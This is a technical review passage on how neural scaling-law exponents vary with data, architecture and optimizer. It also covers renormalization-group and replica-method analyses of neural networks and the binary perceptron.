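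The exponent also depends on the form of the fit. The data exponent of 0.37 for Chinchilla comes from fitting the formula to all the runs together. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a separate power law for each model size, the exponent ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, with a mean of 0.41. The separate fits had about a sixth of the squared error but many more adjustable constants. In nearly all their experiments, the fitted constants also changed with the range of sizes included.

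Measured exponents can depend on how model size is counted. The embedding table, which stores one vector for each token in the vocabulary, can contain most of the weights of a small model. In Barkeshli and colleagues' two-layer transformers, the best number of weights for a compute budget C grew roughly as C^0.5 with this table included and as C^0.74 without it. The 0.5 matches the Chinchilla result and the 0.74 is close to the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020, so whether the table is counted explains much of the disagreement between those two studies. How fast loss falls with size also depends on what else grows. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, found that adding neurons to a recurrent text model lowered its loss much faster if each neuron's number of input connections grew in proportion.

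Exponents, coefficients and floors can also compensate for one another. Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, trained transformers of 50 million to 1.5 billion weights with five optimizers, in more than 250 runs, and first fitted the formula to each optimizer separately. The size exponent was 0.49 for AdamW and 0.34 for Scion, a relative of Muon. At 500 million weights and 50 billion tokens, the two formulas give a floor, a size term and a data term of

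- 2.11 + 0.27 + 0.09 = 2.47 for AdamW,
- 1.80 + 0.50 + 0.16 = 2.46 for Scion.

The losses are almost equal, but the fits divide them differently between the floor and the rest. If the floor is the unpredictability of the text, it can't depend on the optimizer, so at least one fit has the wrong floor. Refitting with one run left out at a time gave AdamW's coefficient A a standard deviation of 4,612 around a value of 4,966.

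*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports a size exponent of 0.16 for AdamW, a third of Volkova and colleagues' value. The two studies used different models, but their AdamW exponents differ by more than those of any two optimizers within either study.

### Changing the data

Many theories trace the power law in the loss to a power law in the data, such as the frequencies of words or skills. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the data must contain one by training a two-layer transformer to predict the next node in random walks on a graph. The graph has 8,192 nodes and 53,292 randomly placed links, an average of about 13 neighbours per node, and neither the graph nor the walks contain a power law. The loss still fell as a power law in both model size and amount of data, which fitted the results better than an exponential curve.

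They then trained the same kind of transformer, under muP, on data that increasingly resembled real language. The simplest data came from a bigram model, which picks each token using only the one before it, with frequencies counted from web text. They then used text generated by transformers with one and two layers, and finally the web text itself. The table gives the mean exponents and their standard deviations across fits.

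| Training data | Size exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks on the graph | 1.03 ± 0.13 | 0.75 ± 0.01 |
| Bigram model of web text | 0.98 ± 0.10 | 0.55 ± 0.05 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 ± 0.06 | 0.47 ± 0.06 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 ± 0.09 | 0.46 ± 0.05 |
| Web text | 0.50 ± 0.13 | 0.41 ± 0.09 |

The size exponent halves from top to bottom, with most of the drop between bigrams and one-layer text. The last two rows agree within error. The data exponent changes less, especially among the four language datasets. It also varies within one kind of data. On a graph with about 1,000 nodes and 5,000 links, the two exponents were 0.67 and 0.68.

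The loss can therefore follow a power law even when the data does not, at least over the range tested. For random walks, this is partly because counting how often each node follows each other node gives an estimate whose excess loss falls as 1/D, which is a power law. The transformers had an exponent of 0.75, so their excess loss fell more slowly with additional data than it would with counting.

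Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer models on web text under standard parameterization and found a size exponent of 0.35, compared with 0.50 under muP. They call this evidence preliminary. The two sets of runs also differed in context length (100 tokens versus 50) and batch size (512 sequences versus 100), so the parameterization may not explain the whole gap.

The data exponent can change even when the inputs stay the same. In *Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression*, Čadež and Kim (2025) trained networks to estimate three physical parameters of a magnetic material from simulated images. For fully connected networks with three hidden layers of 4 to 512 neurons, the exponent ranged from 0.8 to 1.8 for one parameter and from 1.4 to 2.3 for another. It generally rose with network size, but a convolutional network and a vision transformer of comparable size did not follow this trend.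 The fits did not include an error floor. A network with four neurons per layer probably has a higher floor than one with 512, which would lower its fitted exponent and could explain part of the rise.

### Changing the architecture

Two loss curves with the same exponent and floor never cross, because the ratio of their heights above the floor is constant. A change in the ranking of architectures as they grow is therefore evidence that something besides the coefficient differs. Wang (2026) reports in *Coupled Scaling* that Tay and colleagues found such changes in 2022 when they compared ten language-model architectures under matched training. Different floors could also make the curves cross, so this result alone does not establish different exponents.

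Molecular force fields give more direct evidence. A neural force field predicts a molecule's energy and the force on each atom from the atoms' positions. If the molecule rotates, the energy stays the same and the forces rotate with it. An equivariant network has this rule built in, whereas an unconstrained one must learn it from examples. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four architectures on up to 34 million examples, each used once.

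| Architecture | Geometric information it uses | Size exponent | Data exponent | Compute exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained network | Relative positions, no symmetry | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| EGNN | Vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| eSEN | Higher-order quantities that rotate with the molecule | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

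The unconstrained network needs about 130 times as much compute to halve its loss, and eSEN needs about 5.6 times as much. According to the fitted curves, the unconstrained network's loss is 1.3 times eSEN's at 10¹⁵ operations and 4.4 times at 10¹⁷.

Some of the usual fitting problems are less serious here. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh estimated the compute exponents both from the best loss at each compute budget and from the size and data exponents, and the results mostly agreed. They set the loss floor to zero after separate fits put it near zero for all four architectures. They took eSEN's settings from earlier work but tuned the other three architectures, so unequal tuning is unlikely to explain eSEN's advantage.

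Symmetry may not be the only reason exponents differ between these architectures. GemNet-OC uses only quantities that rotation leaves unchanged, yet it scales better than EGNN, which tracks vectors, so the number of atoms that interact in each step may also matter. Cleaner evidence for the effect of symmetry comes from eSEN, where raising the highest order of the geometric quantities from 2 to 4 increased the compute exponent while the rest of the design stayed the same.

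Symmetry also reduces the dimension of the problem, but probably by too little to explain the change in the size exponent. The molecules average about 27 atoms, or 81 coordinates, and rotations account for only three of them. If the molecules filled this whole space, the data-manifold formula 4/d would raise the exponent from 0.049 to 0.051, whereas the measured exponent nearly tripled. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that symmetry may do more than reduce the dimension.

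Teaching the symmetry through training had a different effect from building it into the network. They added a penalty to the unconstrained network's loss for errors on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. The data exponent rose slightly and the size exponent fell, while the compute exponent stayed at about 0.14. Each example took six times as much compute, so the network needed more compute to reach the same loss. They tested only one kind of penalty, and note that Brehmer and colleagues found a larger size exponent for unconstrained networks on a different geometric task.

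Wang's review describes two other comparisons with opposing results. Cagnetta and colleagues (2025) trained networks on artificial languages with a hierarchical structure and found that convolutional networks, whose local connections match the hierarchy, scaled faster than transformers. Bansal and colleagues (2022) found that the data exponent in machine translation stayed stable under several changes to the system.

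### Changing the optimizer

Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, report that the optimizer has a large effect on the size exponent in a simple model. Their networks have up to 5,000 random ReLU neurons, and only the readout is trained. The variance of the i-th input falls as i^(−1−s). They compared gradient descent with the natural gradient, which rescales the gradient so that learning is equally fast in directions of high and low curvature. At s = 1, which they consider characteristic of language, the exponent was 0.31 ± 0.02 for the natural gradient and 0.12 ± 0.07 for gradient descent. At s = 0.25, where the variances are more equal, the exponents were 0.35 and 0.30, respectively.

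Unfinished training may account for much of this gap. Gradient descent stopped after 2,000 steps, whereas the natural-gradient result came from solving for the best readout directly. The step size was 1.5 divided by the largest curvature, so 2,000 steps multiply the error in a direction with curvature r times the largest by about e^(−3000r). Directions with r below 1/3000 therefore stay mostly unlearned however many neurons the network has, and adding neurons helps less than it would if training had finished. Because the loss is convex, gradient descent would reach essentially the same minimum as the natural gradient if it ran long enough, and the exponents would agree. The experiment is therefore good evidence only that the optimizer can change the size exponent at a fixed number of steps.

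For transformers, Volkova and colleagues propose a formula in which all optimizers share the exponents:

L = A/(ρ_N N)^α + B/(ρ_D D)^β + E.

They fit A, B, E and the exponents to AdamW, and then fit only ρ_N and ρ_D for each other optimizer. An optimizer with ρ_D = 2 learns from each token as if there were two. They report that, for two model families trained on different datasets, this formula gives more stable fits and much smaller extrapolation errors than a separate formula for each optimizer. Better extrapolation does not prove that the exponents are equal, since a formula with two free constants is less likely to fit noise than one with five. It suggests that any difference is too small to estimate reliably from models that span a factor of 30 in size.

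*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) also finds nearly identical compute exponents, about 0.05, for AdamW, Muon and a modified Muon. Muon and its modified version reached a fixed loss with 1.55 and 2.01 times less compute than AdamW. But the fits don't include a term for irreducible loss, which makes different exponents look alike. If 30 percent of the loss were reducible, true exponents of 0.15 and 0.20 would appear as 0.045 and 0.060.

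A more sensitive test is to compare the compute two optimizers need to reach the same loss. If they share an exponent and a loss floor, the ratio of the two compute requirements stays constant as the models grow. If one exponent is 5 percent larger, the ratio grows as C^0.05, or about 32 percent over a 250-fold range of compute.

The results of this test conflict. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) covered about that range with Adana, a variant of AdamW whose memory of past gradients lengthens during training. AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as much compute as Adana, and Adana's advantage persisted or grew with scale, while Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank. Ramani and Jain cite Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), who kept an advantage of about 1.4 for Muon and similar optimizers in models of up to 1.4 billion weights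 by scaling the hyperparameters carefully. Ramani and Jain also cite *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers*, which found that the advantage fell from about 1.4 to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion weights. An advantage that shrinks with size could therefore come from hyperparameters that suit small models better than large ones.

Evaluating the fitted formulas in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* at 7 billion weights and 20 tokens per weight gives a loss of 2.573 for Muon and 2.571 for AdamW. The difference is smaller than the fits' typical errors, 0.005 and 0.003, so it gives no real reason to expect Muon to fall behind AdamW.

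### Fixed exponents or a fit between system and task

The work on translation and most of the optimizer results agree with Liu and Gore's proposal that current language models share exponents but differ in their coefficients. The alternative is that an exponent depends on how well a system's structure and training suit the task. The results for force fields and for convolutional networks on hierarchical data support this alternative most strongly.

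Both readings could be right if only a narrow class of systems has fixed exponents. Liu and Gore's time exponent applies only when output distributions are sharply peaked. In the random walks, the correct distribution is flat over about 13 nodes, so an exponent of 0.75 there does not contradict their result. Force fields have no softmax over a vocabulary, so they may also fall outside the class.

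The two-layer models of web text are harder to reconcile with Liu and Gore's formula, which predicts that the loss falls as 1/width when depth is fixed. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, widening the models with standard parameterization from 64 to 2,048 multiplies their number of weights by about 60, because the embedding table dominates in narrow models. A size exponent of 0.35 then corresponds to a width exponent of about 0.42. For the muP models, the same conversion turns 0.50 into about 0.65. Both width exponents are well below the predicted 1. Liu and Gore could reply that such shallow models, with contexts of 50 or 100 tokens, are outside the class. That defence would be more convincing with a rule, stated before the measurement, for which models belong to the class.

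An experiment that separates the two readings has to vary the system and the task together. It could train a convolutional network and a transformer on two artificial languages, one with a local hierarchy and one in which the informative token can be anywhere. If the exponents are fixed, they should be the same for both architectures on both languages. If they depend on how well the architecture fits the task, the convolutional network should have the larger exponent on the first language and the transformer on the second. This reversal would also rule out the simpler explanation that one architecture scales better on every task. Wang proposes a similar design and recommends measuring each system's representations before fitting its loss curve, to predict the exponent from them rather than explain it afterwards.

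Artificial data would also remove the uncertainty about the loss floor, because the lowest achievable loss for a random walk can be calculated exactly. It is the average logarithm of the number of neighbours, about 2.6 for the graph above. With a known floor, exponents of 0.30 and 0.33 produce a 15 percent difference in reducible loss over a 100-fold range of sizes. Each size would need its own hyperparameter search, but Barkeshli and colleagues point out that choosing the best possible optimizer separately for every size might remove the power law altogether, because small models often fail to learn functions that they could represent.

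### What a shared exponent reveals about learning

An exponent describes how fast the average loss falls, and very different learned functions can have the same one. The transformers trained on random walks learned which nodes of a random graph are linked, while those trained on bigrams learned which tokens tend to follow which in English, yet their size exponents were 1.03 and 0.98. Text generated by a two-layer transformer and real web text both gave an exponent of 0.50, although real text contains structure that a two-layer model does not capture.

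A difference in exponents is more informative. It shows that one system gains more from each additional weight or example, but it does not explain why. The four force fields differ in more than their symmetry, and their loss curves do not show which molecular features they use. In Cagnetta and colleagues' experiments, the evidence that networks had acquired the hierarchy came from probes, simple models trained to read information from hidden activations.

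## The renormalization group applied to neural networks

In physics, the renormalization group (RG) explains why systems as different as a magnet and a fluid can have the same critical exponents. Several groups have looked for a version that would explain why different neural networks share properties.

### Removing spins from a chain

The simplest worked case is the one-dimensional Ising model, the first example in Mehta and Schwab's *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning* (2014). The model is a chain of spins sᵢ, each equal to 1 or −1, and a configuration has probability proportional to exp(J Σᵢ sᵢsᵢ₊₁). When the coupling J is positive, neighbouring spins tend to be equal.

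An RG step first removes every second spin by summing over its two possible values. Summing over s₂, which sits between s₁ and s₃, gives

e^(J(s₁+s₃)) + e^(−J(s₁+s₃)) = 2 cosh(J(s₁ + s₃)).

This is 2 cosh(2J) if s₁ and s₃ agree and 2 if they differ. A direct coupling J′ between s₁ and s₃ has the same effect if e^(2J′) = cosh(2J), or equivalently

tanh J′ = tanh² J.

The surviving spins are now two spacings apart. The step ends by making that distance the new unit of length, which gives another Ising chain with a different coupling. Starting from J = 1, repeated steps give couplings of 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.013.

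A fixed point is a coupling that the step leaves unchanged. The chain has one at J = 0, where the spins are independent, and one at J = ∞, where they all agree. Near J = 0, each step turns a small coupling J into about J², so the coupling shrinks toward zero with repeated steps and is an irrelevant perturbation. Near J = ∞, t = e^(−2J) measures the departure from perfect agreement, and this perturbation is relevant because each step roughly doubles it.

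The rate at which t grows determines the exponent relating t to the correlation length ξ, the distance over which spins still tend to align. Each step halves ξ in the new units and doubles t, so ξ must be proportional to 1/t. The exact solution confirms this, with a correlation length of about 27 spacings at J = 2 and 202 at J = 3.

With only one parameter, the chain cannot show how different systems come to look alike. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016), give a model of images that can. If φ is the brightness at each point, minus the logarithm of an image's probability is

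∫ [y₀φ² + y₁(∇φ)² + y₂(∇²φ)² + …] d²r.

The parameters penalize brightness, slopes, curvature and so on. Averaging the pixels in b × b blocks and rescaling multiplies yᵢ by b^(2−2i). With b = 2, each step multiplies y₀ by 4, leaves y₁ unchanged (physicists call such a parameter marginal) and divides y₂ by 4, so after five steps y₂ is about a thousandth of its original value. Two collections of images that differ only in y₂ and the later parameters therefore look the same at large scales, although their fine textures can be quite different.

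### Four questions for a network

A network has no obvious equivalent of the distance between spins. Any proposal to apply RG to networks therefore has to answer four questions:

1. What plays the role of scale?
2. Which variables does a step remove?
3. What is the fixed point?
4. Which exponent does the procedure predict?

Without rescaling, the system after a renormalization step can't be compared with the system before it, so there is no fixed point and no way to classify perturbations as relevant or irrelevant.

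### Stacked Boltzmann machines

Mehta and Schwab apply RG to restricted Boltzmann machines. These have visible units v, which represent data such as black and white pixels, and hidden units h. Each combination of v and h has a probability proportional to e^(−E(v,h)), where the energy E contains a weight for every pair of a visible and a hidden unit. Training adjusts the weights so that the distribution of the visible units matches that of the data as closely as possible. In a stack, the hidden units of one machine become the visible units of the next.

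Their starting point in physics is a method by Leo Kadanoff that adds coarse spins h to a system, couples them to the original spins v through a function T(v, h), and then sums over v. Mehta and Schwab choose

T(v, h) = H(v) − E(v, h),

where H is minus the logarithm of the data's probability. The coarse spins then have exactly the same distribution as the machine's hidden units.

The algebra is correct, but the equation defines a T for any weights, including untrained ones, so it does not show that hidden units keep large-scale features and discard fine detail. To look for that, Mehta and Schwab trained a stack with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units on samples from a two-dimensional Ising model slightly above its critical temperature. The hidden units came to depend on local blocks of spins, and the blocks grew from layer to layer, much as they do when a physicist averages over blocks.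 However, the training included a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. Since nearby spins are the most strongly correlated, any sparse model of these data might form local blocks. Mehta and Schwab also did not compare any exponent with the known values for the Ising model.

Lin and colleagues object that RG has little to do with unsupervised learning, in which a network looks for patterns without being told what to predict. They regard it as closer to supervised learning because a physicist decides in advance that large-scale quantities matter. For example, a liquid's temperature is almost enough to predict whether it will burn someone's finger, but a different question might need other details.

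An earlier version of their paper, by Lin and Tegmark alone, also claimed that the mapping itself was invalid. Its counterexample was a transformation that preserves the free energy, a single number computed by summing over all configurations, but not the distribution of the original spins. Schwab and Mehta (2016), in *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"*, agree that preserving the free energy is not enough. But they reply that an exact version of Kadanoff's method has to meet a stronger condition, that the sum of e^(T(v,h)) over h equals 1 for every v, and that the counterexample violates it. They attribute part of the misunderstanding to a mistake in their 2014 paper, which presented the two conditions as equivalent.

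The reply defends the mapping but explicitly does not address the other criticisms. For a Boltzmann machine, the stronger condition holds exactly when the machine reproduces the data distribution perfectly. A machine can meet this condition even if its hidden units are no coarser than its visible ones.

### Depth as the direction of flow

*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* treats each layer of a random network as one step of a flow. The flow acts on the kernel, the covariance of neuron inputs calculated layer by layer in an earlier section. For a single network input, the kernel is the variance of a neuron's input, written K. The networks here have no biases.

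For ReLU, each layer multiplies K by C_W/2, where C_W sets the variance of the weights. At C_W = 1.9, K falls to 0.6 percent of its starting value after 100 layers, and at C_W = 2.1 it grows 130-fold. K stays constant only at C_W = 2, a choice called critical initialization, and any deviation from this value acts as a relevant perturbation. All scale-invariant activation functions, which are straight lines on either side of zero, behave the same way, but the critical C_W depends on their slopes.

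For tanh, the critical value is C_W = 1. Expanding tanh for small inputs gives

K_{ℓ+1} ≈ K_ℓ − 2K_ℓ²,

so K falls as 1/(2ℓ) with depth ℓ. For the sine function the same calculation gives 1/ℓ. After 100 layers the kernels are about 0.005 and 0.01. The two functions share an exponent of 1 and differ in the coefficient, which comes from the cubic term of their Taylor series. *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (2021) states the general rule that within a class, only a few Taylor coefficients of the activation function matter.

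The same paper describes the infinite-width limit as generally an unstable fixed point of this flow. The deviations from Gaussian behaviour described earlier, which grow in proportion to depth divided by width, are an example of this instability. Width is therefore a detail that matters more as depth increases.

### Order and chaos

A second kernel calculation asks what happens to the difference between two inputs. Let ρ be 1 minus the correlation between the signals that they produce in a layer. For smooth activation functions such as tanh, a small ρ changes from layer to layer approximately as

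ρ_{ℓ+1} ≈ χρ_ℓ − cρ_ℓ²,

where χ is C_W times the average squared slope of the activation function and c is a constant. If χ is below 1, differences die out and a deep network gives almost the same output for every input. This is the ordered phase. If χ is above 1, small differences grow, which is the chaotic phase. Gradients tend to vanish in the first phase and explode in the second, so the boundary between them is the usual target for initialization.

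Tamai, Okubo and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks*, compare this boundary to an absorbing phase transition, in which a system can enter some state but never leave it, as when an epidemic dies out. Depth plays the role of time, and the absorbing state is reached when two signals become identical, since later layers can never separate them.

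The exponents follow from the equation for ρ. At the boundary, ρ falls as 1/(cℓ). If χ = 1 + ε, with ε small and positive, ρ settles at ε/c, so its final value is proportional to ε, an exponent of 1. It takes about 1/ε layers to settle, or around 100 layers when ε = 0.01, which gives a second exponent of 1. These are the exponents of the mean-field class of absorbing transitions, the class without spatial structure. When Tamai and colleagues rescaled the curves for several smooth activation functions by their predicted constants, they coincided except in the first few layers.

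ReLU behaves differently because its slope jumps at zero. The correlation formula given earlier for critical ReLU networks implies that ρ falls as about 44/ℓ², which is a decay exponent of 2. Measuring this exponent in a random network could distinguish the two classes.

Convolutional networks also seem to differ from fully connected ones. Tamai and colleagues report numerical evidence that convolutional networks belong to the directed percolation class, which describes activity that spreads only to neighbouring positions. That class has a decay exponent of about 0.16 in one spatial dimension.

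These predictions concern networks before training. Tamai and colleagues also analysed gradient descent and found that starting at the boundary is necessary but not sufficient for the best generalization in deep networks. They use the scaling laws that RG explains in physics, but they never remove variables.

### Removing what the data cannot determine

*Neural Networks and Quantum Field Theory* (2020) treats a wide network's output as a slightly non-Gaussian random field over the space of inputs. Integrals over all inputs diverge, so the paper restricts them with a cutoff, and the renormalization group describes how the theory's coefficients depend on that cutoff. The scale here is part of the calculation, since changing the cutoff does not change the network.

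Jefferson, Maiti and colleagues (2024), in *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes*, define scale in terms of learning. They order the kernel's modes from largest to smallest eigenvalue and remove those that the training data cannot determine. The procedure stops at the first mode the network can learn, so the dataset sets the lower end of the flow.

In the simplest case, the removed modes affect the rest only by changing the ridge parameter κ, which sets how much mismatch with the training labels the fit allows. An unlearned mode with eigenvalue λ adds random variation to the outputs, which acts on the remaining modes like extra label noise of variance λ. Modes with eigenvalues below κ/P are unlearnable, where P is the number of training examples. If λ_k = 1/k², κ = 0.01 and P = 100, the limit of learning is initially at mode 100. Removing the modes beyond 100 adds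 about 0.01 to κ, which moves the limit to mode 71. The newly unlearnable modes raise κ further, and in this rough calculation the limit settles near mode 62, with κ at about 0.026.

The scaling exponent depends on whether κ starts at zero. As before, a and b describe the decay of the eigenvalues and of the target's power. With a fixed nonzero κ, the error falls as P^(−b/(1+a)). If κ starts at zero, all of the effective κ comes from the removed modes, the number of learned modes grows in proportion to P, and the error falls as P^(−b). For a = 1 and b = 0.5, the exponents are 0.25 and 0.5 respectively. With κ = 0.01, the learning curve should change from the steeper slope to the shallower one at around 200 examples. Jefferson and colleagues recover known scaling laws from their flow for power-law spectra.

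The simple result requires the unlearned modes to be uncorrelated and approximately Gaussian over the data. If they are correlated, κ depends on the input, and the target can also shift. The procedure also has no rescaling step, so it does not identify a fixed point or classify perturbations as relevant or irrelevant.

### A flow with rescaling

Peraza Coppola and colleagues add that step. They study wide networks that train by Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with random noise, until the distribution of outputs stops changing. Let f_k and y_k be the coefficients of the network's output and of the target on mode k. At infinite width, the logarithm of the probability of an output is, up to a constant,

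−½ Σ_k f_k²/λ_k − (P/2κ) Σ_k (f_k − y_k)².

The first term pulls each coefficient towards zero, most strongly where the eigenvalue is small, and the second pulls it towards the target. To this they add a weak nonlinearity,

−PU [Σ_k (f_k − y_k)²]²,

where U measures its strength. The term can represent the effects of finite width or a fourth-power term in the loss.

An RG step starts with modes 1 to Λ and removes those above Λ/s, where s is slightly larger than 1. It then relabels mode k as sk, so that the list again ends at Λ, and rescales the outputs so that the first term keeps its form. Each step multiplies P/κ by s^(1+a). If a = 1, a series of steps that removes half the modes multiplies P/κ by 4. The flow ends at the boundary between learned and unlearned modes.

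In most physical theories, a perturbation grows as s^γ, where γ is a single number called its scaling dimension. This rule fails here because the modes are discrete and the nonlinear term contains the square of each one. The average of (f_k − y_k)² is a squared mean plus a variance. The squared mean varies smoothly with k, and its contribution follows the ordinary rule with γ = 2b. Each variance belongs to a single mode, and its contribution is smaller by a factor of s. Peraza Coppola and colleagues therefore replace the scaling dimension with a scaling interval from 2b − 1 to 2b. In the case they treat in most detail, b = 1 + a. For a = 0.2, the interval runs from 1.4 to 2.4, and U is relevant because the whole interval is above zero.

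More data makes the nonlinearity U matter less, although a relevant nonlinearity would normally matter more in larger systems. The error comes mainly from modes near the boundary between learned and unlearned ones. More data moves this boundary towards finer modes, so the flow ends sooner and U grows less. Two networks with different values of U therefore become more alike as P increases, and both approach the Gaussian process, which is the fixed point. This is a universality claim about the exponents of the loss as P → ∞, for the class of weakly nonlinear networks with the same a and b.

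The theory also predicts how fast the differences disappear as the dataset size P grows. At a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, the part of the Gaussian process's loss that comes from the error of the average prediction falls as P^(−0.25), and the part that comes from random variation between trained networks falls as P^(−0.17). The slowest correction shrinks relative to the leading term as P^(−1/6), so halving its relative size takes 64 times as much data. Peraza Coppola and colleagues warn that such corrections may be significant at any realistic dataset size.

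The Gaussian process is thus unstable under the flow in depth and stable under the flow in data. These results do not contradict each other, because the two flows use different notions of scale. A more serious difficulty is that the networks in the width experiments by Vyas and colleagues moved away from their infinite-width limit as they trained on more examples. These networks fall outside the class the prediction covers, because they learned features and their limit was not a Gaussian process, but they show that the prediction does not extend to all wide networks.

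### Numerical checks and restrictions

Peraza Coppola and colleagues simulated Langevin training at a = 0.2, b = 0.3 and U = 0.05. The RG predicted the average error on each mode more accurately than either the Gaussian process or a first-order correction to it. These predictions were least accurate for modes near the learning boundary. The RG also predicted the variance of the outputs well.

They then used the flow to transfer hyperparameters between dataset sizes. A system with 500 examples had larger errors per mode than one with 1,000 examples and the same settings. After they changed κ and U to the values given by the flow, the smaller system matched the larger one on their shared modes. The test is artificial, and they say it relies heavily on strong regularization.

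They compared their learning-curve formulas with a numerical solution of their own flow equations, and the two agreed above about a million examples. This tests the approximations in the formulas, but not whether a trained network follows them.

The theory also assumes a large κ, in which case training and test error are the same, so it cannot describe overfitting. It treats U as small and ignores the more complicated interactions that the flow generates. It has no counterpart of the Wilson-Fisher fixed point, the non-Gaussian fixed point that determines the exponents of many physical systems. Peraza Coppola and colleagues leave comparisons with real-world networks to future work.

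### Which proposals predict a number

| Proposal | Scale | What a step removes | Fixed point | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta and Schwab | Layer of the stack | Units of the layer below | None identified | None |
| *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* | Depth | Details of earlier layers | Constant kernel (ReLU), zero (tanh) | Kernel constant or falling as 1/depth |
| Tamai and colleagues | Depth, as time | Nothing | Identical signals | Exponents of 1 for smooth functions |
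| Jefferson and colleagues | Kernel eigenvalue | Unlearnable modes | None, without rescaling | Effective κ and known scaling laws |
| Peraza Coppola and colleagues | Kernel eigenvalue | Unlearnable modes, then rescaling | Gaussian process | Loss exponents and their corrections |

Mehta and Schwab's mapping is algebraically exact but remains an analogy in practice. The predictions about depth are the easiest to test because they apply to random networks, which need no training. They help in choosing initial weights, but they do not depend on the task, so they cannot determine what a network learns from it.

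The two theories based on kernel modes describe trained networks only in or near the kernel regime. Strong feature learning can change the exponents, as it does in the two-layer linear networks discussed earlier whenever b is below 1 + a. Peraza Coppola and colleagues find that their fixed point becomes unstable only when b is below zero, and describe this as consistent with the result for linear networks. However, the two thresholds differ. When b is between zero and 1 + a, the fixed point is stable against a weak nonlinearity, but a network that strongly reshapes its features may not keep the Gaussian exponents.

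Of the proposals in the table, only Mehta and Schwab's deals with trained networks whose features can move far from initialization, and it predicts no exponent. An RG for such networks would need a notion of scale that changes during training, because the kernel's modes change with the features.

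## Which statistical-physics predictions have been proved

Physicists derived most of the renormalization-group results for trained networks without proving them. We can partly judge how far to trust these results from older derivations of the same kind, whose answers mathematicians have had decades to check. Many of the older derivations concern spin glasses, which are magnets whose spins interact through random couplings. Montanari (2026) describes the link to learning in *Spin Glass Concepts in Computer Science, Statistics, and Learning*. Spin-glass theory studies the near-minima of random functions of many variables, and a training loss is such a function because it depends on random data.

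### A neuron that memorizes patterns

The standard test case is a single neuron with N weights, each 1 or −1, known as the Ising or binary perceptron. A pattern is a list of N independent standard normal numbers, and the neuron stores it if the sum of its entries, each multiplied by the matching weight, is at least zero. The capacity is the largest number of random patterns that a single choice of weights can store, divided by N.

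In 1989, Krauth and Mézard predicted that binary weights have a capacity of about 0.833 patterns per weight. If they are right, 1,000 weights cannot store typical sets of 900 patterns. The average number of solutions is nevertheless enormous. Let Z be the number of settings of N binary weights that store all of M patterns. A given setting stores each pattern with probability 1/2, so the average of Z is 2^(N−M), which is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, in this example. The average is this large because rare sets of patterns have enormous numbers of solutions. The average of log Z describes typical sets much better, but it is harder to calculate.

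### The replica method

The replica method calculates the average of log Z in five steps. Physicists first soften the storage condition so that Z is never zero.

1. Rewrite the logarithm as the limit of (Zⁿ − 1)/n as n → 0, which turns the problem into averaging Zⁿ.
2. Calculate that average for whole numbers n. Zⁿ counts lists of n solutions to the same patterns, called replicas. For any one pattern, the sums of the n replicas are jointly normal, so the average depends only on the overlaps, the average products of two replicas' weights.
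3. Let N go to infinity with n fixed, so that one set of overlaps dominates.
4. Assume a form for the dominant overlaps. The simplest assumption, replica symmetry, gives every pair of replicas the same overlap q.
5. Apply the resulting formula to fractional n and let n go to zero.

The first two steps are exact, and mathematicians can often justify the third for whole n. The method is not rigorous in three places. First, the average of log Z at a given size requires n → 0 before N → ∞, and the method reverses this order. Second, a function's values at whole numbers do not determine its values between them. Adding sin(πn) to the logarithm of the average of Zⁿ leaves it unchanged at whole n but changes its slope at zero, the quantity wanted, by π. Third, the symmetry assumption can be false. The number of pairs of replicas, n(n − 1)/2, also becomes negative for n between 0 and 1 (it is −1/8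 at n = 1/2), so physicists minimize over q where they would normally maximize.

For the binary perceptron with M = αN patterns, the symmetric calculation predicts that (log Z)/N approaches

G = E[log 2cosh(√ψ z)] + α E[log H(z√(q/(1 − q)))] − ψ(1 − q)/2.

Here E averages over a standard normal z, H(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds a, and q and ψ are the values at which G is stationary. G reaches zero at α ≈ 0.833, where q is about 0.56, so two typical solutions near capacity should agree on about 78 percent of their weights. The formula does not predict which weights.

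### The cavity method and dynamical mean-field theory

The cavity method reaches the same formula without fractional n by adding one variable to a large system and calculating the change in log Z. *The Constructive Cavity Method for the Ising Perceptron* (Franchini, Concetti and Bardella, 2026) traces the three terms of G, in order, to adding a weight, adding α patterns per weight, and correcting for the rescaling of the old interactions as N grows. A new weight responds to a sum of many small random contributions, which the method treats as normal with variance ψ. This requires the existing variables to be nearly uncorrelated across typical solutions, an assumption that plays the same role as replica symmetry. Hu and Lu prove Gaussian equivalence with a rigorous cavity argument, in which they remove one training example and examine how the readout responds.

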